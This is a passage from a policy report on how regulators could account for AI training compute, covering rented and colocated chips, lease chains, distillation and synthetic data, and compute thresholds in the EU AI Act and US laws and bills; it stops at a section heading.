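A compute ledger can avoid this problem. The company that runs the chips can enter every operation as direct compute and note whom it ran each job for. The company that ordered the job can enter it as rented compute, whatever the contract calls the arrangement. Carbon accountants already do something similar when time is the only variable. Under guidance from GHG Protocol (2022), a company that leases an asset for part of a year counts only that part, and a developer could likewise record only the hours when it held the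 chips.

### Colocation

In a colocation centre, customers install servers they own or lease in a building that another company runs. The operator provides the space, power and cooling. Some of the building's electricity runs the customers' servers (the IT load), and the rest runs cooling, lights and other equipment (the overhead).

Under the GHG Protocol, when companies use operational control, the customer reports the IT load under Scope 2 and the overhead under Scope 3, and the operator does the reverse. If the servers in a centre use 60 gigawatt-hours a year and the overhead takes 20, the customer reports 60 under Scope 2 and the operator reports 20, which add up to the 80 that the centre drew from the grid.

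The split is only a suggestion. If the operator reports the whole building because its name is on the electricity bill, and the customer also reports the IT load, their Scope 2 figures add up to 140. If the operator leaves the IT load to the customer, and the customer reports the whole service as a Scope 3 purchase, only 20 appears in Scope 2. The GHG Protocol recommends that the operator and customer cooperate, but acknowledges that "no concrete rules exist" for these centres.

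Customers often cannot get the data that cooperation requires. Computer Weekly's *What you need to know before emissions regulators come knocking*, an opinion article, says that few colocation operators offer tenants a tool for estimating emissions. It also says, based on conversations with operators, that few have contract terms for exchanging the data that regulators require. By contrast, Equinix, one of the largest operators, gives customers calculated emissions figures through an online portal and has independent auditors check its own emissions and energy data.

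This problem is smaller for a compute ledger, because cooling equipment performs no training operations and so leaves no overhead to divide. The only question is who controls the servers. A developer that installs its own chips in someone else's building should record the chips' work as direct compute. If it rents the chips too, their work is rented compute. The building's operator, who may never touch the servers, has no compute to record but can still confirm how much power they drew.

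### Chains of leases

Cloud companies also rent from one another. A large provider short of capacity may rent a smaller company's cluster and sell time on it to an AI developer. At the July 2026 meeting, a member of the GHG Protocol's working group asked about this pattern of asset owner, lease-holder and end user. The Protocol's staff replied that a task force would look at such cases once the group had settled the general approach.

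*An Allocation Model for Attributing Emissions in Multi-tenant Cloud Data Centers* (2023) points out that the GHG Protocol's older guidance for the information technology industry has no method for a company that is a tenant in shared data centres and serves its software from them to many customers of its own.

Without a rule, the company in the middle would probably record the chips it rents, and the developer would record them again. Ten units of compute on the owner's chips would become twenty units of rented compute, and a fourth company in the chain would make it thirty. The direct lines would still be correct, since only the owner runs the chips, but the rented lines would add up to more compute than was actually rented.

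When a company lets a haulage firm charge electric lorries at the company's site and bills the firm for the power, the GHG Protocol treats the company as an energy retailer. The company reports the emissions from that electricity under Scope 3 because it has passed the electricity on. A compute ledger could apply the same reasoning. A cloud company would enter only the rented chip time it uses itself, and list the rest as sold on, with the name of the buyer. Only the last company in the chain, which decides what the chips calculate, would enter the resold time as rented compute.

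If Anthropic moved work from rented chips to the Google chips it planned to buy, that same work would shift from the rented line to the direct line. A regulator following one developer from year to year therefore has to look at the sum of the two lines.

### Matching the provider's records with its tenants'

Because a chip can do only a limited amount of work in an hour, the two sides of a rental can check each other. For any provider and any period:

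H = T + S + I

A provider's account of its available chip-hours balances when H = T + S + I. H is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, T is the total hours that tenants used, S is the provider's own use, and I is the time that the chips were idle or under repair. The same identity applies to a company in the middle of a chain, with H standing for the hours it rented from others. If every company in the chain balances its account, each hour used has exactly one final user.

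Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. It rents to two developers, A and B, and to a smaller cloud company, C. Company C passes all its time on to developer D, which the provider has never dealt with. The table shows the provider's records next to what each company declares to a regulator.

| Who used the chips | Provider's records (million chip-hours) | Companies' declarations (million chip-hours) |
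|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | 50 | 50 |
| Developer A | 80 | 60 |
| Developer B | 40 | 40 |
| Cloud company C | 20 | 20 |
| Developer D, a customer of C | none | 20 |
| Idle or under repair | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 216 | 216 |

Both columns add up to 216 million, so a regulator who compared only the totals would be satisfied. But Developer A left out 20 million chip-hours, and C and D both claimed a different 20 million, so the two errors cancel out.

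Under the rule for chains, C's entry falls to zero because it sold on all 20 million hours it took in. The declarations then add up to 196 million hours, leaving a shortfall of 20 million. The shortfall belongs to A, the only customer whose declaration differs from the provider's records. If the chips can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieve 35 per cent of that, A's missing hours amount to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

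A may have an innocent explanation. Cloud companies often sell reserved capacity, and a tenant pays for reserved chips even if it doesn't use them. If A left a quarter of its chips unused, the provider's invoice and A's own logs would differ by 20 million hours without either being wrong. The ledger therefore needs separate entries for hours reserved and hours used, and the hours used have to come from records of what the chips were doing.

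Even a small percentage discrepancy can represent a large amount of compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which would provide about 15 billion chip-hours over a year. If OpenAI's declarations and its providers' records differed by 1 per cent, the gap at 35 per cent utilisation would be about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train a very large model. An auditor of company accounts might accept a 1 per cent error, but a compute regulator would have to trace it to particular jobs.

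The identity also depends on an accurate H, because a provider that concealed a whole building could still balance its books. The count of installed chips should therefore come from another source, such as the chipmaker's sales records. Erben and colleagues suggest regulators could require chip vendors to disclose these records for large transactions. They also mention satellite images and energy monitoring as ways to find undeclared clusters, though they would reserve the more intrusive methods for companies already under suspicion. The American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is exactly the peak of the imaginary cluster of 100,000 chips.

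### What a cloud company can see and certify

Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information in order to bill customers and keep the machines running. Erben and colleagues divide the information a regulator would want from these companies into the type of work and its size.

A provider can often infer what kind of work a customer is doing from the hardware they rent. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network for several weeks is probably training a large model, because few other tasks need that setup. A provider could classify work more finely by applying fixed rules or a machine-learning classifier to data on how activity varies across the cluster.

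The cloud provider can estimate a customer's compute use in two ways. The simpler one applies the hardware-based method to all the chips available to the customer, with an assumed utilisation. The more precise one uses records of activity, such as the traffic between chips. Both give only an upper limit on the compute of a single training run, because the customer may have used the same chips for experiments, for serving users or for several models.

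An upper limit is still useful to a tenant that wants to show it is below a threshold. Suppose a developer rents one million chip-hours, again on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Even at 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the usual range for language models, the chips could have performed at most 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The provider can certify that none of the developer's runs on its site came near 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody has to look at the developer's data or code.

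The certificate fails if the developer has the same contract with five providers, because together they could supply 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues describe splitting work between providers as a way to evade this kind of check. Training one model across five companies' sites would be awkward, but a developer could use different sites for different stages. To detect this, a regulator would have to collect certificates from every provider and know that the five customers were the same company.

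A provider's confirmation is less reliable when the provider also has an interest in the model. Google owns both a cloud business and an AI laboratory, so its certificate for its own laboratory would be little more than a second declaration by the same company. A regulator would then need an outside auditor, of the kind Equinix uses for its emissions.

Providers also cannot see where a model's training data came from. If a tenant sells a teacher model's answers through an interface, its cloud provider can see that the chips are busy and perhaps that a lot of text is going out, but it has no record of which buyers later trained a student model on those answers.

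### Whether regulators may ask for the records

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the compute used in training, and the Commission can request it. The Commission can then compare a developer's two estimates with each other, and perhaps with its energy use. It cannot detect a developer that has falsified all of its figures consistently, because every figure comes from that developer.

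The EU is in a much weaker position with cloud companies. Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the legal authority to obtain data from cloud providers, or to make them identify their customers, "remains unclear" under the Act. About three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also have to enforce its law abroad or reach agreements with other governments, above all the United States. Cloud companies may also refuse requests by arguing that their customers' work is confidential.

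They therefore suggest considering a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof of compliance. An honest developer could easily support its declaration this way, but a dishonest one would not ask for the records, so the arrangement is better at confirming declared training runs than at finding hidden ones, unless regulators treat missing records as a reason to investigate.

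Finding hidden runs requires knowing who the customers are. Rules against money laundering have long required banks to verify their clients' identities, and "know your customer" proposals for computing would extend that duty to cloud companies. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (also a co-author of the study by Erben and colleagues) published a detailed scheme for the United States in 2023. Under such a scheme, a provider would identify any customer with access to more than a set amount of compute. Depending on its purpose, the record could include the customer's corporate structure, ultimate owners and intended use of the compute. A regulator could consult the records when it suspected a particular company, or require providers to report certain customers without being asked. Records of ultimate owners would help with the five-provider problem because they could show that five subsidiaries belonged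 to one developer.

A basic version was American policy for a time. The 2023 executive order required US cloud providers to identify any foreign person training a highly capable model on their machines and to report the training to the Secretary of Commerce. The requirement did not cover American customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the largest. The order has since been revoked, so it no longer provides a legal basis even for reporting foreign customers.

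### What the contract says and what the machine did

Carbon accountants have learned from Scope 2 that a contract can correspond poorly to the physical events it refers to. Companies in many markets have to report both a location-based Scope 2 figure, which uses the grid's average emission rate, and a market-based figure, which uses the contracted supply and can include certificates. A generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it produces, and may sell the certificate with the electricity ("bundled") or separately to a buyer elsewhere.

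Generating a megawatt-hour of electricity emits about 840 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent in coal-heavy West Virginia and about 80 in Seattle, which relies on hydropower. A data centre in West Virginia that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours has location-based emissions of 840 tonnes. If it buys 1,000 certificates from wind farms across the continent, its market-based emissions fall to zero, although it still draws the same power from the same grid. It could also use electricity at night and buy certificates for solar power generated at noon, because the current rules match purchases to consumption over a year.

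David Patterson, a computer scientist at Google, compiled 2023 figures in an article for SIGARCH, a computer architecture society. Amazon reported 15.7 million tonnes by location and 2.8 million by market, a difference of 82 per cent. Microsoft reported 8.1 million and 0.4 million, a difference of 95 per cent. Unbundled certificates covered more than half of each company's energy use. Patterson argues that these certificates rarely lead to clean generation that would not have been built anyway. He has an interest in the argument, since Google does not rely on unbundled certificates and aims to match its consumption hour by hour. But his figures come from company reports and the *Financial Times*.

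He also gives Google's average emissions for 2023 under three methods, all covering the same machines. The location-based average was 366 kilograms per megawatt-hour and the market-based average was 135. When Google counted only clean electricity from the same grid in the same hour, the figure was 212.

The GHG Protocol proposed in late 2025 to make the third method the rule for market-based claims. Companies would have had to match clean purchases to consumption by the hour and within a region where the power could reach them. Patterson cites several academic studies that found such matching speeds up the move to clean grids. Data-centre operators and landlords opposed the change. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, called the hourly method "beyond the resources of most operators and electricity suppliers", but welcomed the changes to the location-based method.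 RER and Nareit (2026), two American property-industry groups, wrote that only a handful of large companies could buy clean power that precisely, and that even those could rarely do so for all their needs. The two groups backed an alternative from nine members of the working group, who wanted hourly matching to stay optional.

The hourly requirement received very low support in the consultation, according to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*. About two thirds of the responses came from companies, industry groups and consultants, most of whom would have had to do the extra work or advise on it. The GHG Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, nevertheless told Trellis that the largest group of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard but did not agree on what it should be. Until the new rules are settled, the GHG Protocol advises companies that want to start early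 to publish physical and market-based emissions separately, without subtracting one from the other.

The strongest practical objection to hourly matching applies only partly to chips. In a joint submission, described on RER's website, the property groups pointed out that landlords often lack even monthly data on their tenants' energy use. A cloud company in the middle of a lease chain could likewise have an invoice for the cluster but not know what its customer ran there. The groups also argued that any matching of a purchase to a kilowatt-hour is artificial, because electricity does not flow according to contracts. Chips do not have this problem. Power from every plant mixes on the grid, whereas the software that runs a cluster assigns each job to particular chips at particular times, and the provider can keep the log.

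Dated records also show how compute use was spread over the year, which a yearly total does not. Renting 10,000 chips for a year and renting 40,000 chips for three months both come to 87.6 million chip-hours, and the annual invoices could look the same. But the first developer may be serving users at a steady rate, while the second is more likely to be training a large model.

Compute has no equivalent of the renewable certificate yet, but a cap could create one. Suppose a treaty limited each developer to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year and let developers trade what they did not use. A developer that performed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could comply by buying an allowance of 3 × 10²⁵. If its ledger showed only 5 × 10²⁵, a regulator would know that the developer had complied but not how large a model it had trained. The traded amount belongs in a separate column, next to the operations the chips performed.

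## Compute embodied in teacher models and synthetic data

A developer can log direct and rented compute while its jobs run, but most upstream compute is used earlier. It goes into training the teacher and running it to produce the text or probabilities from which the student learns. Training the student is a third use of compute.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, put all three quantities in one sum. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter per token for a forward pass, it is:

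C ≈ 6 × Ps × Ds + a × 2 × Pt × Ds + b × 6 × Pt × Dt

Ps is the number of parameters in the student, and Ds is the number of tokens it trains on. Pt and Dt are the same quantities for the teacher. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher over the student's training text, and to train the teacher. Running the teacher takes only a forward pass, so a teacher three times the student's size uses as much compute to process a text as the student uses to train on it.

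The factors a and b, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher model's compute the account includes. They are accounting choices and do not change how much compute was used.

### How a student learns from probabilities

Ordinary pre-training adjusts a model's parameters to make the token that actually comes next in a text more probable. If the text reads "She poured the milk into a" and the next word is "jug", this training treats "jug" as right and every other word as equally wrong. A teacher model might instead assign a probability of 40 per cent to "glass", 25 per cent to "jug", 15 per cent to "bowl" and almost zero to "piano".

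To distil from probabilities, the developer chooses a body of text, which may be human-written. The teacher processes this text and calculates probabilities for the next token at every position. The student processes the same text and makes its own predictions, and training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. The developer can run the teacher alongside the student or store the teacher's probabilities beforehand. The full list for each position has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so developers may store only the most likely tokens.

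The teacher generates no text in this method, so there are no rejected drafts, and the length of the text is enough to calculate the teacher's compute. However, the student's developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which a company that sells only finished answers may not provide.

### How a teacher writes synthetic data

Synthetic data takes more steps. Microsoft's phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, is a well-documented case. Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe 50 types of synthetic dataset and name OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher. The techniques varied, but the main steps were these:

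1. The developers collected "seeds", which are passages from web pages, books and code, and filtered them for educational value.
2. They gathered questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. If all the answers agreed, they discarded the question as too easy. If the answers were entirely inconsistent, they discarded it as too hard or ambiguous.
3. A model rewrote the seeds as exercises, discussions and worked reasoning.
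4. A model criticised its own drafts and wrote improved versions.
5. The developers tested the results where they could, for example by running generated code.

In another technique, a model wrote instructions for an existing piece of code. The developers kept the instructions only if code regenerated from them closely matched the original.

At each of these steps, the model reads or writes tokens that never reach the student. If a teacher answers a question eight times and the developers then discard the question, those answers still use as much compute as eight that the student sees. Reading a prompt also takes about two operations per parameter per token. The compute for generating a dataset therefore depends on everything the teacher read and wrote. If one draft in four is kept, the teacher wrote 20 trillion tokens to produce a dataset of 5 trillion, and an estimate based on the finished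 dataset would be a quarter of the true figure. A compute ledger should include rejected drafts for the same reason it should include abandoned training runs.

Repeated training on the same synthetic data can also lead to overcounting. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* shows that synthetic data made up 40 per cent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens in phi-4's pre-training. Only about 290 billion of the synthetic tokens were unique, and phi-4 trained on each of them nearly 14 times on average. The teacher needed to generate them only once. A regulator who multiplied all 4 trillion synthetic tokens by the teacher's compute per token would therefore count the same generation work nearly 14 times.

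Teachers also do work that adds no text to the dataset. For one stage of phi-4's post-training, two OpenAI models and phi-4 itself answered a set of prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better in each of about 850,000 pairs. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, describes two related cases. Reward models score another model's answers during training, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used models to build whole practice environments for Kimi K2, with tasks and marking schemes. The simplest rule for a ledger would be to count every run of another model whose output determines what the student learns.

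### A teacher, a dataset and a student

Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP training a large teacher. The teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token, so it needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP to generate one. It generates 20 trillion tokens, including drafts the developer rejects, which takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer keeps the dataset private and trains a student on it, using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for post-training.

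| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Cumulative total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Post-training the student | 1 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Running the teacher to generate data | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |

The student's own training compute is 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its lineage total is nearly six times as much. The student would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP if the regulator counted only its own training, but above it if the regulator also counted the compute used to generate its data. Existing laws differ on what to count. Epoch AI has asked whether a smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its data, and left the question open.

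The last two rows count as upstream compute for the student model, although they are direct or rented compute in the developer's yearly account. If the developer had bought the dataset from another company, both rows would be upstream in both accounts.

Generating more data takes more compute, but the compute used to train the teacher is the same however little of its output the student uses. If the student had learned from only 20 million of the teacher's tokens, generating them would have taken a negligible 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The student's lineage total would still include the full 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher, unless the ledger had a rule for assigning the student only a share.

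### Whether distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured each model's cross-entropy, a score for how badly it predicts text. They then fitted an equation that predicts a student's cross-entropy from its size, the amount of text it learned from and the teacher's cross-entropy. The predictions were accurate to about 1 per cent.

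They then used the equation to compare distillation with ordinary pre-training at the same total compute under four accounting scenarios, which correspond to setting a and b in the sum above to 0 or 1. The table applies the same scenarios to the imaginary student. The totals work the same way, even though this student trains on generated text and Busbridge and colleagues studied training on a teacher's probabilities.

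| Counted besides the student's training | Imaginary student's total (FLOP) | Busbridge and colleagues' result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 × 10²⁵ | Distillation can win, up to a limit |
| Running the teacher | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Distillation can win, up to a limit |
| Training the teacher | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | Ordinary training wins |
| Both | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | Ordinary training wins |

If the teacher's training compute isn't counted, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training up to a certain compute budget, beyond which ordinary training catches up. That budget is higher for larger students. If the teacher's training is counted, ordinary training gives the better model at every budget. Busbridge and colleagues write that this should be expected, since otherwise an indirect method would beat direct training with the same resources. Distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher already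 exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching several students.

A developer that counts only its own student can therefore report a saving that disappears once it also counts the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a total compute budget. For a student of more than about 10 billion parameters and a budget above 10²⁵ FLOP, the best split is about a third each for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. An account of the student's training alone would then include only about a third of the compute. For the imaginary student it would include only 17 per cent, because the teacher uses far more compute than a developer would choose if it wanted just one student.

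The 10²⁵ figure is an extrapolation, because even an experiment combining the largest model tested with the longest text would have taken only about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Also, cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts text, while a regulator cares more about what the model can do.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about lineage totals. Improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because a small student could not imitate a much stronger model. Two students with the same training could therefore have very different lineage totals, and the one with the larger total could be the weaker model.

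DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, shows how large the gap between the two totals can be. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. If training BERT took 100 units, DistilBERT's own training took 3 and its lineage total was at least 103.

### Energy measurements of distillation

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the electricity used at each stage of distillation, running everything on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter model from OLMo-2, a family with public weights and training methods, and the students had 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters. The students were already pre-trained, so the experiments covered only fine-tuning on instruction following, mathematics and code.

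They compared three methods. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learned from the answers in the original dataset. In distillation from probabilities, it also learned from the teacher's 100 most likely candidates for each token, which the teacher had calculated in advance. In the synthetic method, the teacher wrote new answers to the same prompts, and the student learned from those. The quality score in the table is the student's score as a share of the teacher's, averaged over five tests.

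| Student's parameters | Method | Training the student (kWh) | Whole process (kWh) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Ordinary | 6.30 | 7.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 billion | Probabilities | 5.20 | 16.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 billion | Synthetic | 5.35 | 16.65 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 18.45 | 19.50 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | Probabilities | 16.35 | 28.40 | 0.78 |
| 7 billion | Synthetic | 16.60 | 28.25 | 0.79 |
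| 13 billion | Ordinary | 33.15 | 34.60 | 0.99 |
| 13 billion | Probabilities | 30.05 | 42.50 | 0.82 |
| 13 billion | Synthetic | 28.65 | 40.70 | 0.85 |

Training a distilled student took less energy than ordinary fine-tuning at every size, because the student stopped improving after fewer steps. But the whole distillation process, including running the teacher, took more energy than fine-tuning at every size, and about 2.4 times as much for the smallest student. Most of the difference came from running the teacher, which took 11.0 kWh to calculate the probabilities or 10.6 kWh to generate the answers, whatever the student's size.

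The teacher's energy use is fixed, so reusing its outputs to train more students lowers the energy per student. Lambert and Luccioni calculate the break-even point by dividing the teacher's energy by the energy saved in training each student. For the student with 7 billion parameters, distilling from probabilities saves 2.1 kWh, so it takes 5.2 students, or six in practice, to offset the teacher's 11.0 kWh. The break-even point is about ten students for the smallest student model and about four for the largest. For the largest student trained on synthetic data, the published threshold is about 23, but the paper's own energy figures imply 2.4, so the published number is probably missing a decimal point.

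The break-even figures don't account for quality. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, the distilled students scored well below the ordinary ones, so a developer would be saving energy but getting a worse model. The figures also leave out the energy used to train the teacher and add only the energy used to run it. Including the training energy would make distillation look even worse. Lambert and Luccioni warn that the thresholds depend on the hardware and models they used. Electricity use is also only a rough guide to the number of operations.

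They recommend that developers report energy for the student and for the whole process separately, and state how often they expect to reuse the teacher's work. They also propose that developers publish stored probabilities and synthetic datasets with a record of the settings, the licence and the energy used to produce them. If that record also included a FLOP figure, the next developer would have most of what it needs to fill in its upstream line.

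### Phi-4 and Llama 4

Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4 took about 25 per cent of the model's pre-training compute budget. It calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example because synthetic data made up so much of its training text. It does not show how it reached the estimate, but the published details allow a rough check.

Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the formula 6 × P × D gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for pre-training. Abdin and colleagues put the synthetic data at about 400 billion tokens. If generating it took a quarter as much compute as pre-training, or 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, each token would have taken about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. That matches a forward pass through a model that uses about 260 billion parameters per token. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, the teacher model, so nobody outside the company can confirm whether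 this estimate is right.

The number of tokens is also uncertain. The table of phi-4's training mixture lists 290 billion tokens of synthetic data and 290 billion of rewritten web pages, or 580 billion together. Neither figure appears to include rejected drafts. If GPT-4o wrote three tokens for every one that the developers kept, Epoch AI's estimated share for phi-4 would be closer to 75 per cent than 25, assuming the estimate covers only the finished text. Generating the imaginary student's data takes two thirds as much compute as pre-training the student, a larger share than Epoch AI estimates for phi-4.

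Phi-4 also did better than its teacher, GPT-4o, on some tests and worse on others. It scored 56.1 against GPT-4o's 50.6 on graduate-level science questions and 80.4 against 74.6 on competition mathematics, but 3.0 against 39.4 on short factual questions. Abdin and colleagues see the first two results as evidence that their method does more than copy the teacher. If they are right, part of phi-4's ability came from how Microsoft chose and filtered the data, and GPT-4o's training compute would be a poor guide to what phi-4 can do.

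Meta's Llama 4 family raises a different accounting problem. Epoch AI reports that Meta trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from a larger one called Behemoth, though the medium-sized one, Maverick, was technically "codistilled". In codistillation, the student learns while the teacher is still training, so one forward pass through the teacher can serve both. If the developer assigns that pass to the teacher's training, the student's total includes almost none of the compute used to run the teacher. If the developer assigns it to the student, the teacher's total is too low, and assigning it to both counts it twice. A developer would need to choose one rule and state it.

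Epoch AI's training-compute figures include pre-training and post-training but exclude synthetic data generation. Its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute includes synthetic data generation in the roughly $4.5 billion that did not go to final training runs, but does not separate it from experiments and basic research.

### What a buyer can learn about a closed teacher

Microsoft did not own GPT-4o's developer outright, and many companies that use a teacher model are only customers of its maker. They pay by the token, so their invoices show the number of input and output tokens and usually the model's name, but not its parameter count, the chips it ran on or the compute used to train it. Carbon accountants have the same problem with purchased goods. When a supplier provides no data, they may multiply the amount spent by an average emission factor for that kind of product.

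A buyer could try the same approach with compute. Suppose, with invented prices, that the teacher's owner charges $4 per million tokens and a chip rents for $2 an hour. If the owner spent the whole price on chips, each million tokens would use two chip-hours. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 30 per cent of that speed, would perform 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, or 2.2 × 10¹² per token. Generating 20 trillion tokens would then take 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the figure in the example.

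The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If half the price is profit and other costs, the estimate falls to 2.2 × 10²⁵. Chips often run further below their peak speed when a model writes one token at a time, and at 10 per cent of peak speed the estimate falls further, to about 7 × 10²⁴. If the provider sold below cost to win customers, the estimate should be higher. A discount could also lower a student's recorded compute even if the chips did the same work.

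The price per token gives even less information about the teacher's training, because the provider spreads that cost over future sales that nobody else can predict, so outsiders have to use other evidence. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI estimated between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI inferred the compute from the model's test scores. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, it estimated the training cost from the cluster size, run length and rental price of chips. Its estimates ranged from 40,000 to 100,000 chips and from 90 to 165 days.

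A ninefold range centred on the hypothetical teacher's compute would run from about 1 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The student's lineage total could then be anywhere from 2.1 × 10²⁶ to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, even though the developer knew exactly how much compute went into training the student and generating the data.

A developer's statement can sometimes settle part of the question. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This rules out a more expensive teacher, but smaller models could still have supplied training data.

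A regulator could avoid most of the guesswork by collecting data from both the buyer and the provider. The buyer would report the teacher's name and the number of tokens it bought, both of which are on the invoice. The provider would confidentially report the compute per token and the teacher's total training compute, and the regulator would calculate the embodied compute. This works only if the provider is within the regulator's jurisdiction, and only for outputs the provider knows it sold.

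### Outputs taken without the provider's consent

A developer that takes a teacher's outputs without the provider's consent may have paid for them, but it would not want to record the invoice in a ledger. Tiwari (2026) points out in *Learning or Extraction?* that a competitor can buy access, stay within the usage limits and collect enough outputs to imitate the model. Major providers forbid customers from training competing systems on their models' outputs, but a contract binds only the customer who signed it, so a company that buys the outputs from a data broker may be breaking no contract. Its invoice would come from the broker and need not name the teacher.

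Such cases have become a diplomatic issue. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3. No court or regulator has ruled on the accusation.

Collecting 20 trillion tokens in 90 days would mean drawing about 2.6 million tokens a second from the provider, which would be hard to hide. Fine-tuning needs far fewer tokens. One stage of phi-4's post-training used about 8 billion, or roughly 1,000 a second over 90 days, which a developer could spread across many accounts. At the imaginary teacher's compute per token, generating 8 billion tokens takes 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.02 per cent of the student's own training compute. If this data went unrecorded, a ledger that included only the compute used to generate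 data would miss almost nothing, but one that also included the teacher's training would miss 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the student's lineage total.

On 5 August 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, in the U.S. Senate, which referred it to its banking committee. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, by getting round access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid training on the outputs. Training that complies with the owner's terms, or that the owner has expressly authorised, does not count.

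The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to determine which foreign persons had carried out such attacks, and would publish a list of those responsible in the past year. The government would then have to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and freeze their property in the United States. The President could waive either penalty after certifying to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest.

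Senator Bill Hagerty's office, in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), argued that these attacks evade American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, among other things. On this argument, a company can use a model's outputs to get the benefit of compute without the chips, and an upstream line would try to record the same benefit. But the bill does not require anyone to measure or report compute, and it covers only foreign persons, so an American company that did the same thing would not appear on the list.

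The bill would still produce some of the evidence that a ledger needs. It would let officials infer the purpose of an extraction from its volume, the coordinated use of several accounts, and its timing relative to another model's development. Model owners could also share information with the Commerce Department voluntarily and in confidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information with each other to detect such extraction by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. If their logs included token counts, a regulator could estimate the compute used to generate the data even if the student model's developer declared nothing.

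The definition of distillation attacks could still change. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a House bill of 22 October that would ask the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a definition with industry. The bill's standards would be voluntary.

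## What existing rules count as a model's training compute

A regulator could compare any of three totals for the imaginary student model with a threshold. Training the student took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting the compute the teacher model used to write the data raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and also counting the teacher's training raises it to 4.1 × 10²⁶.

Four laws and bills now set thresholds of this kind.

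| Law | Status in October 2026 | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 10²⁵ |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill of July 2026 | 10²⁶ |

Each rule uses one total per model, regardless of who owns the chips, so owned and rented compute go into the same figure. The rules differ on upstream compute.

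### How the European Commission counts

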